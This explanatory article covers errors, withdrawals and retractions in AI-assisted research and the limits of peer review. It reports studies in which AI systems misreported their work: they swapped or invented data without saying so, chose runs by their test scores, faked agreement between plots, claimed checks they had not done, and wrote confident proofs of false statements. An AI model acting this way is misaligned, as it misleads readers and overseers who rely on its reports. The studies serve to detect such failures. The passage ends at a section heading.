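# Errors and retractions in AI-assisted research papers, and how flawed results that look plausible are found

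## What counts as an error, a withdrawal and a retraction

AI-assisted research papers are papers for which an AI system did part of the research or writing. Some contain serious errors despite fluent, well-formatted text, and authors, journals and preprint servers have withdrawn or retracted a number of them. Most of the AI systems involved are language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text, code and mathematics. Finding their mistakes is only partly a new technical problem, because the procedures for correcting the scientific record long predate language models and were already slow.

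### Notices that change the record

A *preprint* is a manuscript that its authors make public before a journal has accepted it, usually on a server such as arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science, or bioRxiv, which covers biology. These servers screen submissions but do not peer-review them. *Peer review* starts when the authors submit the manuscript to a journal or conference. An editor asks a few specialists to read it and advise on whether to publish it. If the editor accepts it, the publisher releases a final version, and any substantive change after that needs a public notice.

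A *correction* is a notice that amends a published paper and leaves its main conclusions standing. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' rules, *Corrections and Version Control*, the journal publishes the notice, posts a new version of the article with the changes listed and dated, and archives the old versions. Even a coding error that alters figures throughout a paper needs only a correction if the results keep their direction and implications. Many errors are smaller. In November 2026 the US National Academies delayed a report on corrections and retractions for five days because some of its references gave authors the wrong first names. According to the National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), staff had added references late and nobody had run a final check on them, but the cited papers were real and supported the text.

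An *expression of concern* is a warning, usually from an editor, that a paper may have a serious problem. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, issued separate guidance on these warnings in 2025. Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, summarised it in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE recommends a warning when the concerns are credible but the evidence does not yet show whether the paper needs correcting or retracting, or when an investigation will last several months. The editor may later clear the paper, correct it, retract it, or leave the warning in place permanently.

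A *retraction* is a formal notice from a journal or conference that readers can no longer rely on a published paper. Honest error and misconduct are equally valid grounds under the COPE definition, which is adopted in NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a labelling standard for publishers. The authors, their institution or the editor can start the process. Ideally the authors sign the notice, but ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* allows the editor to be its sole author. The paper stays online under a "retracted" label; publishers delete the text only in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy. If an honest mistake changed the conclusions but the underlying science seems valid, a journal can retract the paper and replace it with a corrected version. The National Academies, in *Corrections and Retractions*, the summary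 of the delayed report, ask editors to judge a paper's reliability separately from any inquiry into blame.

*Withdrawal* means that the authors or the host take back a claim or manuscript, usually before or outside formal publication. On arXiv, the author files the withdrawal and must give a public reason. The server then adds a new version with nothing to download, but earlier versions stay available in full, according to its help page *Withdrawing an article*. On bioRxiv, authors can withdraw a paper if they no longer stand by its conclusions, and bioRxiv can withdraw a paper itself after an author's institution reports fraud or unethical behaviour. It does not investigate complaints because it lacks the resources, according to its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023). Companies can also withdraw papers they release themselves, as OpenAI has done with mathematical manuscripts.

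Publishers do not all use "withdrawal" in this sense. Elsevier uses it for articles that had passed peer review but that the author or editor pulled before final publication (*What are Withdrawn Articles in Press?*). A withdrawal also does not always mean that someone found a mistake. In *WithdrarXiv*, Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, covering the server's whole history up to September 2024, and sorted the stated reasons into ten categories, from critical errors to policy breaches.

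### Four ways of being wrong

The historical examples below come from the Wikipedia article *Retraction in academic publishing*; the last example is hypothetical.

- The claim is false. In 1756, in the earliest retraction on record, Benjamin Wilson gave up his explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, because later discoveries had contradicted it.
- The claim may be true, but the argument fails. In 2025 a journal decided that the evidence in a paper did not support its conclusion, that a cosmic airburst had destroyed the ancient settlement of Tall el-Hammam, and retracted it over the authors' objections.
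- The authors invented or misreported the evidence. Scott Reuben published papers from 1996 to 2009 on trials that he had never run.
- The result is correct but not new. An AI system proves a lemma that a journal printed forty years earlier.

A *flawed result* is a claim that the paper's own argument or evidence does not establish, whether or not the claim is true. A checker can more often decide whether a paper supports its claim than whether the claim is true. In mathematics, a false claim always comes with a failed argument, since no valid proof of it can exist, but a proof of a true theorem can also have a hole, which someone may later mend. In empirical work, a claim can be false even when the researchers made no mistake. If they test at the customary 5 per cent level where no effect exists, they will report one about once in twenty tries, and the paper will contain no faulty step that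 a reader could point to.

ICMJE has a similar rule for corrections. It reserves them for errors of fact that the authors should have recognised at the time, and leaves matters of debate and evolving science to letters and new papers. Under that rule, Wilson's explanation would probably call for a new paper today rather than a retraction.

Some flaws can't be detected by reading the paper. In 2003 *Science* retracted a study of ecstasy and brain damage in primates because the researchers had unintentionally given the animals methamphetamine. Even a careful referee would have had no reason to suspect from the manuscript that the drug was the wrong one.

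A correct result that is not new is not flawed in this sense, though its authors may lose the credit for it. Journals do act when authors conceal the lack of novelty. COPE (2020) listed republishing earlier findings without attribution, disclosure or justification as one of its grounds for retraction.

### From AI-assisted to AI-generated papers

A paper is *AI-assisted* if a human author directs the research and uses a language model to help. The model may only tidy the prose or write a plotting script, or it may take on more of the research. In an *AI-generated* paper, an AI system produces most of the text, as well as the argument or the experiments.

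Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, deliberately left the scientific ideas to groups of agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can use tools. The agents received a short statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress and not stop. Within weeks they had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review it all. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked by September 2026, but they do not vouch for the rest.

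Much work falls in between. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year working on equations of fluid flow with Claude and Codex, the agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and extended a programme that other mathematicians had begun. Gusev and Bernal Neira remark that most researchers who use such tools do so quietly. As a result, a reader often can't tell where on the range a paper lies.

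Journals assume that the author has already checked the work and will answer for it, and that referees then check it again. An author who can generate more than they can read has skipped the first check, and the referees don't know it. The work may also be less novel than it appears, because agents cannot search literature that is closed to them and may rediscover a published result in good faith.

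### What makes a result opaque

A result is *opaque* when readers can see the finished text but little or nothing of how it was produced. The company that built the model may not have released it, so outsiders cannot query it or run it again. The model's reasoning may be unpublished, which hides abandoned attempts and any assumption left out of the write-up. There may also be no human author whom readers can ask to explain a given step.

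Gusev and Bernal Neira describe two results that show how this happens. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. The model proved that more than 66 per cent of the function's nontrivial zeros, certain points whose location matters, lie on one particular line. The previous best result was about 42 per cent. The employee who set the task had no mathematical training and left every mathematical choice to the model. Mathematicians came to understand the proof only afterwards, by reading and condensing it.

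In the other, larger case, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about ten thousand agents, running an internal model, had produced in 88 hours a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, on the order of 100 billion words, and mathematicians received a 166-page report. When Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month, independent reviewers had not yet confirmed or refuted the result. Publishing the full record would not have helped them much, because one person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need roughly 760 years to finish it.

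Three kinds of evidence remain for a checker who cannot inspect the reasoning:

- the text itself, which a person or another model can search for gaps, contradictions and impossible numbers;
- a *formal proof*, written in a language such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step;
- the *workflow record*, meaning the code, logs, data and intermediate outputs from which the paper was made, or, failing that, an independent rerun of the work.

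Different checks find different errors. Reading the text can expose a failed argument, and comparing it with the literature can show that a result is old. A formal proof settles whether the argument holds, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. That comparison is part of the mathematicians' review of the Navier–Stokes result. These checks do little to detect invented data, which can be perfectly consistent on the page. A checker needs the records or a rerun to find it, and even the records might not reveal a mix-up like the one in the ecstasy study if the researchers had written down the wrong drug.

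### Measuring a check

Every check misses some errors and sometimes flags a sound paper. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and a human or machine reviewer marks each paper as suspect or passes it.

| | Flawed papers | Sound papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as suspect | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Passed | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A check run on 100 flawed papers and 900 sound ones might flag 80 of the flawed papers and 90 of the sound ones. Its *catch rate*, the share of flawed papers that it flags, is then 80 per cent. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound papers that it flags, is 10 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of flagged papers that are flawed, is 80 of 170, or about 47 per cent. An editor who acted on every flag would therefore be wrong more often than right, even though the other two rates look respectable.

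Precision depends on how common flawed papers are as well as on the check. If *p* is the share of papers that are flawed, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A check's precision is the share of the papers it flags that are actually flawed, and it depends on how common flawed papers are. Suppose a check flags 80 per cent of flawed papers and 10 per cent of sound ones. If 20 papers in 1,000 are flawed, it flags 16 of them along with 98 sound ones, a precision of 14 per cent. If half the papers are flawed, its precision is 89 per cent. Precision measured on a collection of known bad papers is therefore a poor guide to how the check would perform on a journal's ordinary submissions.

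Some studies count individual errors instead of papers, which can give quite different numbers. A reviewer who finds one of five errors in a manuscript has identified the paper as flawed but has found only a fifth of its errors.

The 20 flawed papers that passed are hard to count in practice, because an editor who follows up every mark learns the check's precision but nothing about the papers it missed. Researchers estimate the catch rate either by adding known mistakes, called *planted errors*, to sound papers or by having experts thoroughly examine a whole set, including the papers that the check passed.

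### How often journals retract papers

Fewer than one academic article in a thousand is retracted, according to Wikipedia's *Retraction in academic publishing*. In PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, about six in ten thousand papers from 1999 to 2022 have been retracted. The rate varies by year and field but is at most a few per thousand.

A retraction count leaves out most errors, because a journal retracts a paper for an error only after somebody notices it, reports it and persuades an editor. The count also includes papers whose findings nobody has shown to be wrong, such as those that journals retract for plagiarism or, under COPE's 2025 guidelines, for undisclosed use of AI.

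Yearly retractions rose from about 1,600 in 2013 to 10,000 in 2023, but much of the jump came from one clean-up, in which the publisher Wiley retracted some 11,000 papers after buying the publisher Hindawi. Retraction Watch, which gave that figure to a US congressional subcommittee in April 2026, called the growing rate a sign of progress and said that journals still retract too slowly and too seldom. Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, found that retractions are more common in the life sciences and rare or absent in several other disciplines. They suggested that fields differ in scrutiny and in how easily papers can be retracted, as well as in research practice. A field may therefore have no retractions because nobody is checking its papers for errors.

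Retractions also come late, typically about 2.4 years after publication, according to Retraction Watch data cited in *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies' study. The National Academies want editors to resolve most cases within 25 weeks of learning of a concern, but that period starts only when somebody raises one. At the present pace, journals will retract most of the bad papers of 2026 in 2028 or later, if at all, so estimates of how often AI-assisted papers are wrong have to come from checking the papers directly.

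## How AI systems produce results that look sound and are not

An automated research system takes a project from an idea to a finished manuscript with little or no human help. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, selects which results to keep and drafts the paper. Flaws can enter at any step, and the drafting tends to hide them because the model writes equally good prose whether or not the experiment worked.

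In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, one of the earliest such systems, and said it could produce papers for about $15 each. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*. Summarising that test in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that five of the 12 experiments the system proposed failed because of coding errors, and that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new. These counts are small and come from an old system, and they don't show which decisions made the papers bad.

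### Choosing the data and the measure

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined those decisions directly in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the successor to Sakana's first version, for four failures: picking easy benchmarks, leaking test data, misusing metrics and reporting only the best run. They invented a task so that neither system could have encountered it in its training data. A program receives sequences of coloured shapes, each labelled "accept" or "reject", and has to learn the hidden rule behind the labels, for example that a sequence must contain exactly three triangles and have a red symbol in fourth place.

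A *benchmark* is a standard dataset on which researchers compare methods, and an author can make a weak method look strong by choosing easy ones. Luo and colleagues asked each system to pick four of 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty, which they listed in shuffled order under random five-letter names. When the list included the best previous score on each benchmark, which revealed its difficulty, The AI Scientist v2 took 47 per cent of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without the scores it took 18 per cent, close to an even spread. Agent Laboratory took the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a selection.

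Machine-learning researchers train a program on one part of their data, tune it on a second (the validation set) and keep a third, the *test set*, for a single final measurement. Leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the program earlier, so that the final score overstates how well the program would do on new data. To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80 or 70 per cent of the labels, so a clearly higher score would suggest leakage.

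They tested for leakage and found none in 20 runs of each system, but the test revealed that both systems had sometimes replaced the supplied data. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent accuracy in three runs and 97 per cent in a fourth. In those runs it had swapped the supplied data for a smaller sample or for data it generated itself, and its papers did not always mention the swap. Agent Laboratory also swapped the data in two runs, according to its logs to make training faster.

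For the metric test, the researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gave extra weight to sequences with many different shapes, the other to sequences with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system that chose measures to make its results look better would report the higher one. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 also often reported both, but in 30 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the condition, it replaced them with measures of its own. Luo and colleagues saw no deliberate misuse in this, but the choices were arbitrary, and a reader would be wrong to assume that the authors picked a measure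 to suit the question.

### Reporting only the best run

Both systems did badly on the remaining failure, which Luo and colleagues call post-hoc selection bias. Each system generates several candidate experiments, and an automatic scoring step chooses which to develop or report. The researchers gave this step sets of five candidates, ranked from best to worst by their training and validation results. They reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. A scoring step that ignored the test set would have kept making the same choices.

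| | Best candidate chosen, original scores | Best candidate chosen, reversed test scores | Worst candidate chosen, original scores | Worst candidate chosen, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the weakest development results about half the time. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted in the same direction, but by less.

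The harm in this is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an agent tests 20 ideas that all have no effect, each at the 5 per cent level. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36 per cent. The chance of at least one "significant" result is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

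If 100 independent tests are run at the 5 per cent level and there is no real effect to find, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4 per cent. Someone who knows that 20 tests were run can correct for them by requiring each to pass at the 0.25 per cent level (5 per cent divided by 20), which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to just under 5 per cent. A reader who sees only the one successful test can't make that correction.

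Choosing the best of many runs also inflates accuracy scores. Twenty programs that guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions will average 50 correct answers, but the luckiest will typically get about 59. Real training runs share data and code, so they are not fully independent and the inflation is usually smaller than this example suggests. But an agent can make a very large number of runs. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites InnovationEval, a case study from the same year in which agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, disclosing this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that went beyond the task's scope.

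### When the data are missing

Some research tasks can't be completed honestly, because a file is empty or a required tool doesn't work. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, built 33 such tasks and gave them to Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models from Chinese companies (Kimi 2.5 Pro, GLM 5 Pro, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). The right response was to acknowledge the problem rather than deliver the requested result. Human annotators judged 36 of the 231 runs (15.6 per cent) to be outright misconduct. They found either misconduct or unsound work that fell short of it in 34.2 per cent of runs.

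In one task, the data file had nine column headings and no rows, but Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave vibration and temperature readings for machines that did not exist, compared them with an international standard and issued a maintenance schedule. In another task, Kimi found an abrupt jump in flame-speed measurements. The jump was physically impossible, but Kimi split the data there, fitted a nearly perfect curve to the clean part and presented the jump as evidence of two combustion regimes. It offered four physical explanations without considering measurement error.

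The 34.2 per cent says little about how often models do this in ordinary work. Besides planting the obstacles, Yang and colleagues had instructed the agents not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. When they removed that instruction from the missing-data tasks, the share of runs with undisclosed invention fell from 13 in 63 to 2 in 63. The number of runs that finished the task with made-up data barely moved, from 36 to 35. So the pressure mostly affected whether the models admitted to the substitution. (The paper also states that every model invented data in all three missing-data tasks, which is hard to square with 36 runs out of 63.)

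None of the seven models peeked at test data or picked flattering metrics, which agrees with what Luo and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned the explicit rules of data science but not to stop when the evidence runs out. That is plausible, although three tasks per type of failure is a small sample.

### From results to manuscript

Even when the experiments are sound, the paper may misreport them. In a 2026 benchmark called *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems, and a language model checked every paper against the agent's files. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the paper described. These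 numbers were misattributed rather than made up, though commentators tended to call the failures fabrication.

Such a number is hard to spot because its size and number of decimals look right. The pass rate is less reliable than the finding about the numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model judge 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the official judge had.

The text can also fail to match the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026), a study of such mismatches, includes a category for fabricated datasets, in which the paper names a dataset but the code uses only a small part of it or generates artificial data instead. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated system that wrote 166 papers. Its developers asked reviewers to check each manuscript for eight kinds of failure, including results from a more favourable configuration than the one in the text. Invented references also enter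 at this stage.

### Proofs of false statements

A mathematical derivation has no data to swap or select, so the argument is the only evidence. The typical failure is a confidently worded proof of a false statement.

A request to prove a statement implies that the statement is true, and language models tend to go along with what a user appears to believe, which is called *sycophancy*. Earlier research cited in *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) traces sycophancy partly to training, in which human raters and automatic scorers sometimes prefer a persuasive answer to a true one. A model that finds no valid argument can still write something that looks like a proof, and one invalid step is enough to reach a false conclusion.

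Petrov and colleagues altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to create 501 plausible but false statements, then asked eleven models to prove them. GPT-5 performed best, producing a "proof" 28.5 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 performed worst, at 70.1 per cent. False proofs were more common on harder problems. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 "proved" the false version in 21 per cent of cases where it could solve the original problem and in 47 per cent where it could not. This pattern is bad for research because the interesting problems there are unsolved.

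The researchers also asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the true opposite of each false statement. It argued for the true side in 97.7 per cent of cases, although it had gone along with more than half of the false statements when asked to prove those. The wording of the request clearly had a large effect on which side the model argued, though this doesn't establish that it could tell which side was right. Telling models to check a statement before proving it helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of going along with false statements by 34 percentage points, but no remedy the researchers tried eliminated the problem.

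AI systems often go wrong by proving a different claim from the one they were given, without noting the change. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tested models on a claim about sets of points in every dimension from two upwards. The claim is true in the plane but false in three dimensions. Every model they tried on it early in 2026 failed. Most proved the claim for the plane and asserted that the rest followed, a step that Gemini 3.1 Pro called trivial in one attempt. Such a proof can be almost entirely correct, and a referee who checks the long calculation but skims the sentence about other dimensions will pass it.

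### A supervised calculation

In *Vibe physics*, a guest essay on Anthropic's website, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research calculation. Physicists use a number called the C-parameter to summarise the shape of the debris that sprays out when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at a kink in the distribution of that number, called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose it partly because he was confident he could do it himself. He gave the model only written instructions and never edited a file.

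The model worked through a plan of 102 tasks and after three days had a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and the theoretical curves agreed with the simulations. Schwartz then read it closely and found that where theory and simulation had disagreed, the model had adjusted parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for the mistake.

The model did something similar with the uncertainties. Schwartz had asked for a band around the main curve that combined three sources of uncertainty by a standard method. The model dropped one source because its effect seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother, which produced a plot that looked just as a physicist would hope.

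The worst error was in the initial formula, on which all the later results depended. The model had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm that this was the problem, and the model then fixed it after one short instruction to derive the missing piece from first principles.

Asking the model to check its own work gave little protection against errors. It reported steps as verified when it had not checked them, and one supposed verification contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. It also tended to stop looking after finding one error. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the calculations too, which caught further mistakes, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. After more than 110 drafts, he had a paper that he stands behind, with a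 final plot that looks much like the faked one. The work took two weeks instead of the year he would normally expect.

This is one person's account of a model that newer ones have replaced, so it gives no error rate, but it shows how much the outcome depended on the supervisor. Someone who could not have done the calculation would have had little chance of noticing the wrong formula, and could have submitted the draft on day three in good faith.

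### Why fluent writing stops being a sign of competence

Editors and referees have long treated careful writing as a sign of careful work, and with human authors it is some evidence of that. A person who easily uses a field's notation and conventions has usually spent years learning the subject, and confused thinking tends to produce vague definitions, clumsy notation or missing steps. But a language model writes polished text whether or not the argument is sound.

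A referee who treats good writing as a sign of sound research will be too generous to machine-written papers. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of sound human manuscripts are well written, but only 30 per cent of flawed ones are. Good writing then triples the odds that a human manuscript is sound. If a model writes 99 per cent of both sound and flawed manuscripts well, good writing does not change the odds.

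The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* quotes the mathematician on an earlier generation of models. Tao said their flawed proofs often looked perfect, and that the errors were hard to find but, once found, so stupid that no human would have made them. A referee who knows where people go wrong may therefore pass quickly over the elementary step where a model made its mistake.

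Polished text can be less thoroughly checked than rough text. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a problem in economic theory in three setups: alone in a single pass, paired with a second model that tried to refute it, and as a team of agents with a reviewer. The single pass produced the most polished text but involved the least checking. The team's output looked the roughest because it was full of notes on unproved steps. Koren tried only one problem, but other manuscripts would also look worse with an honest list of their gaps.

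Supporting material is no more reliable, since a model can write that too. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a laboratory notebook had gaps marked as incomplete. Kimi filled them with a centrifuge speed, a solvent and other details, and attributed these to a "literature correlation". Other models added a limitations section to their reports but did not change the unsupported conclusions.

### Do stronger models make fewer of these errors?

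One objection is that this evidence describes models that are already out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. They found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they checked. The older studies partly support the objection. In BrokenMath, the models that solved more of the original problems tended to "prove" fewer false ones (a correlation of −0.68). In SciIntegrity-Bench, Claude committed outright misconduct in one of 33 tasks, GPT in two and Kimi in 12, although the ranking did not closely follow general ability.

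The best evidence comes from BrokenArXiv, a test that Dekoninck and colleagues introduced in early 2026 and renew regularly. The test has models try to prove claims that recent research papers show to be false. On the first edition, models regularly claimed to have proved them. On the August edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. In 77, the model identified the claim as false, and in the other 91 it said it could not prove the claim. On a companion test of research questions with definite answers, it presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, also claimed no false proofs on the August edition.

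This is a large change from GPT-5's 28.5 per cent a year earlier, though the two tests differ. The BrokenArXiv prompt is to *attempt* a proof, which makes it easier for a model to report failure than a plain instruction to prove the statement. BrokenArXiv also uses only false statements, so it doesn't measure how often a model gives a bad proof of a true one.

A model that is better at mathematics is not automatically better at handling false claims. In September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon answered 88 per cent of the research questions correctly and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 82 per cent, but Gemini scored 50 per cent on the false claims and Opus scored 77 per cent. A model that declined every time would score 67 per cent, so Gemini must often have claimed a proof or changed the statement without saying so.

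Results for experiments appear less encouraging, with 21 passes out of 135 on *Into the Unknown*, even allowing for a strict judge. Part of the problem lies outside the model. If the step that chooses which run to report has access to the test scores, it will tend to pick lucky runs, however capable the model is.

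## Why peer review lets flawed papers through

Most journals and conferences ask referees to assess only the manuscript, so referees mainly find errors that leave a trace in the text. If a paper is based on the luckiest of many runs, the referee reads about that run alone. Authors usually don't share the files from the other runs, and the paper doesn't mention them.

### Two hours with a manuscript

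In one trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, untrained reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript and trained reviewers spent 117, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, an analysis that pooled several such trials. In that time a specialist can read a paper closely, look up a few references and redo a short calculation. That may be enough to notice that a conclusion goes beyond the data, that a table contradicts the abstract or that somebody published the method years ago.

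Few referees could repeat a paper's analysis, and doing so wouldn't be enough to find its flaws. A 2008 commentary, *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or the code, so they can't check the most important parts of a paper. It gives the example of a relative risk reported as 1.70 instead of 1.07, which turns a 7 per cent increase in risk into a 70 per cent increase. A typical epidemiology study reports dozens of such estimates. A wrong one looks like any other number, and someone may later base a policy analysis on it.

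Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah studied hidden faults in automated research systems, such as leaked test data and selective reporting. They built a set of papers to test how well an auditor could detect these faults. Liu and colleagues report that the auditor was right 53.7 per cent of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5 per cent with the workflow record as well. If half the papers in such a set are flawed, random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

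### Trials with planted errors

Referees also miss many errors that they could find in the manuscript itself. Medical journals have measured this by planting errors in manuscripts, and researchers now test language models the same way.

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. The trial tested whether reviewers find more weaknesses when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study and did no better or worse than the others, so the low count probably wasn't a result of reviewers making less effort for an experiment.

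A larger trial at the BMJ tested whether training helps reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and the researchers asked all of them to review the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package and the third got no training. The researchers sent the second and third papers at intervals of several months, each only to people who had reviewed the one before.

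On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 per cent. On the second, the untrained group found an average of 2.13 and the two trained groups about three. Six months after the training, there was no longer evidence of a benefit. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later reported that reviewers most often detected biased randomisation, a fault in how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, which can undermine the whole comparison. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the other reviewers.

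These numbers understate how well the reviewers screened out flawed papers. They caught about 29 per cent of the errors, but between 58 and 70 per cent of them recommended rejecting the first paper, with the higher figure coming from those who went on to review at least one more. A referee needs only one or two serious errors to reject a paper, and Schroter and colleagues suspect that some stopped looking once they had enough. Neither trial gives a false-alarm rate, because no reviewer received the paper in its original state, and some of those who recommended rejection might have rejected that version too.

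Journals usually ask more than one referee, which helps less than one might hope. If each of three referees independently had a 29 per cent chance of finding any given error, together they would find

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent of the errors. The real figure would be lower, because some errors are easy and all three referees find those, while others are hard and all three miss them.

Planted errors are artificial, and the BMJ papers were worse than those its reviewers normally see. But reviewers did no better with naturally occurring faults in a study cited in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, where they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. All of this evidence comes from medical papers written by people. It also covers only faults that a reader could in principle have seen, so reviewers presumably catch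 an even smaller share of faults that lie outside the manuscript.

### A machine-written paper at a workshop

In early 2025 Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts generated entirely by The AI Scientist v2 for ordinary review at a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited negative results. Its organisers and the conference leadership had agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written but not which ones.

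The reviewers gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The successful paper reported that a mathematical penalty meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways did not work as hoped. Sakana withdrew the paper before publication, as it had agreed to do with any that passed review.

Sakana's own account, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), lists embarrassing citation errors in the manuscripts. One manuscript credited the LSTM, a type of neural network, to a 2016 author instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. The company judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference and noted that workshops accept 60 to 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for the conference. *Nature*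 published the developers' paper on the system in 2026.

One acceptance out of three is weak evidence of how often such papers would pass. But it shows that three reviewers who had been warned about machine-written submissions could still score one above the acceptance threshold. They could not see how the system had arrived at its results, and Luo and colleagues later found that the same version of the system tends to pick experiments by their test scores.

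### More papers than readers

Writing a paper takes much less time than it did before language models, but reviewing one takes roughly as long. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

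Submissions rose by about 4 per cent despite the cap, reaching 42,152 in October, a record at the time (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The total might have risen further without the cap, but a limit of two papers a month only restrains people who would have submitted three or more. Others can still go from no papers to one, or from one to two.

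arXiv moderators only screen papers, so the heavier burden falls on the journals and conferences to which many of the same manuscripts go next. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and collected 76,139 reviews, according to figures in Liu and colleagues. If each review took two hours, as at the BMJ, that would be about 152,000 hours, or some 76 years of full-time work, for one conference in one year.

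Authors are under the same time pressure. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who save time by using AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The rest spend less or none, and leave whatever they don't check to the referees.

### When the reviewer is a language model

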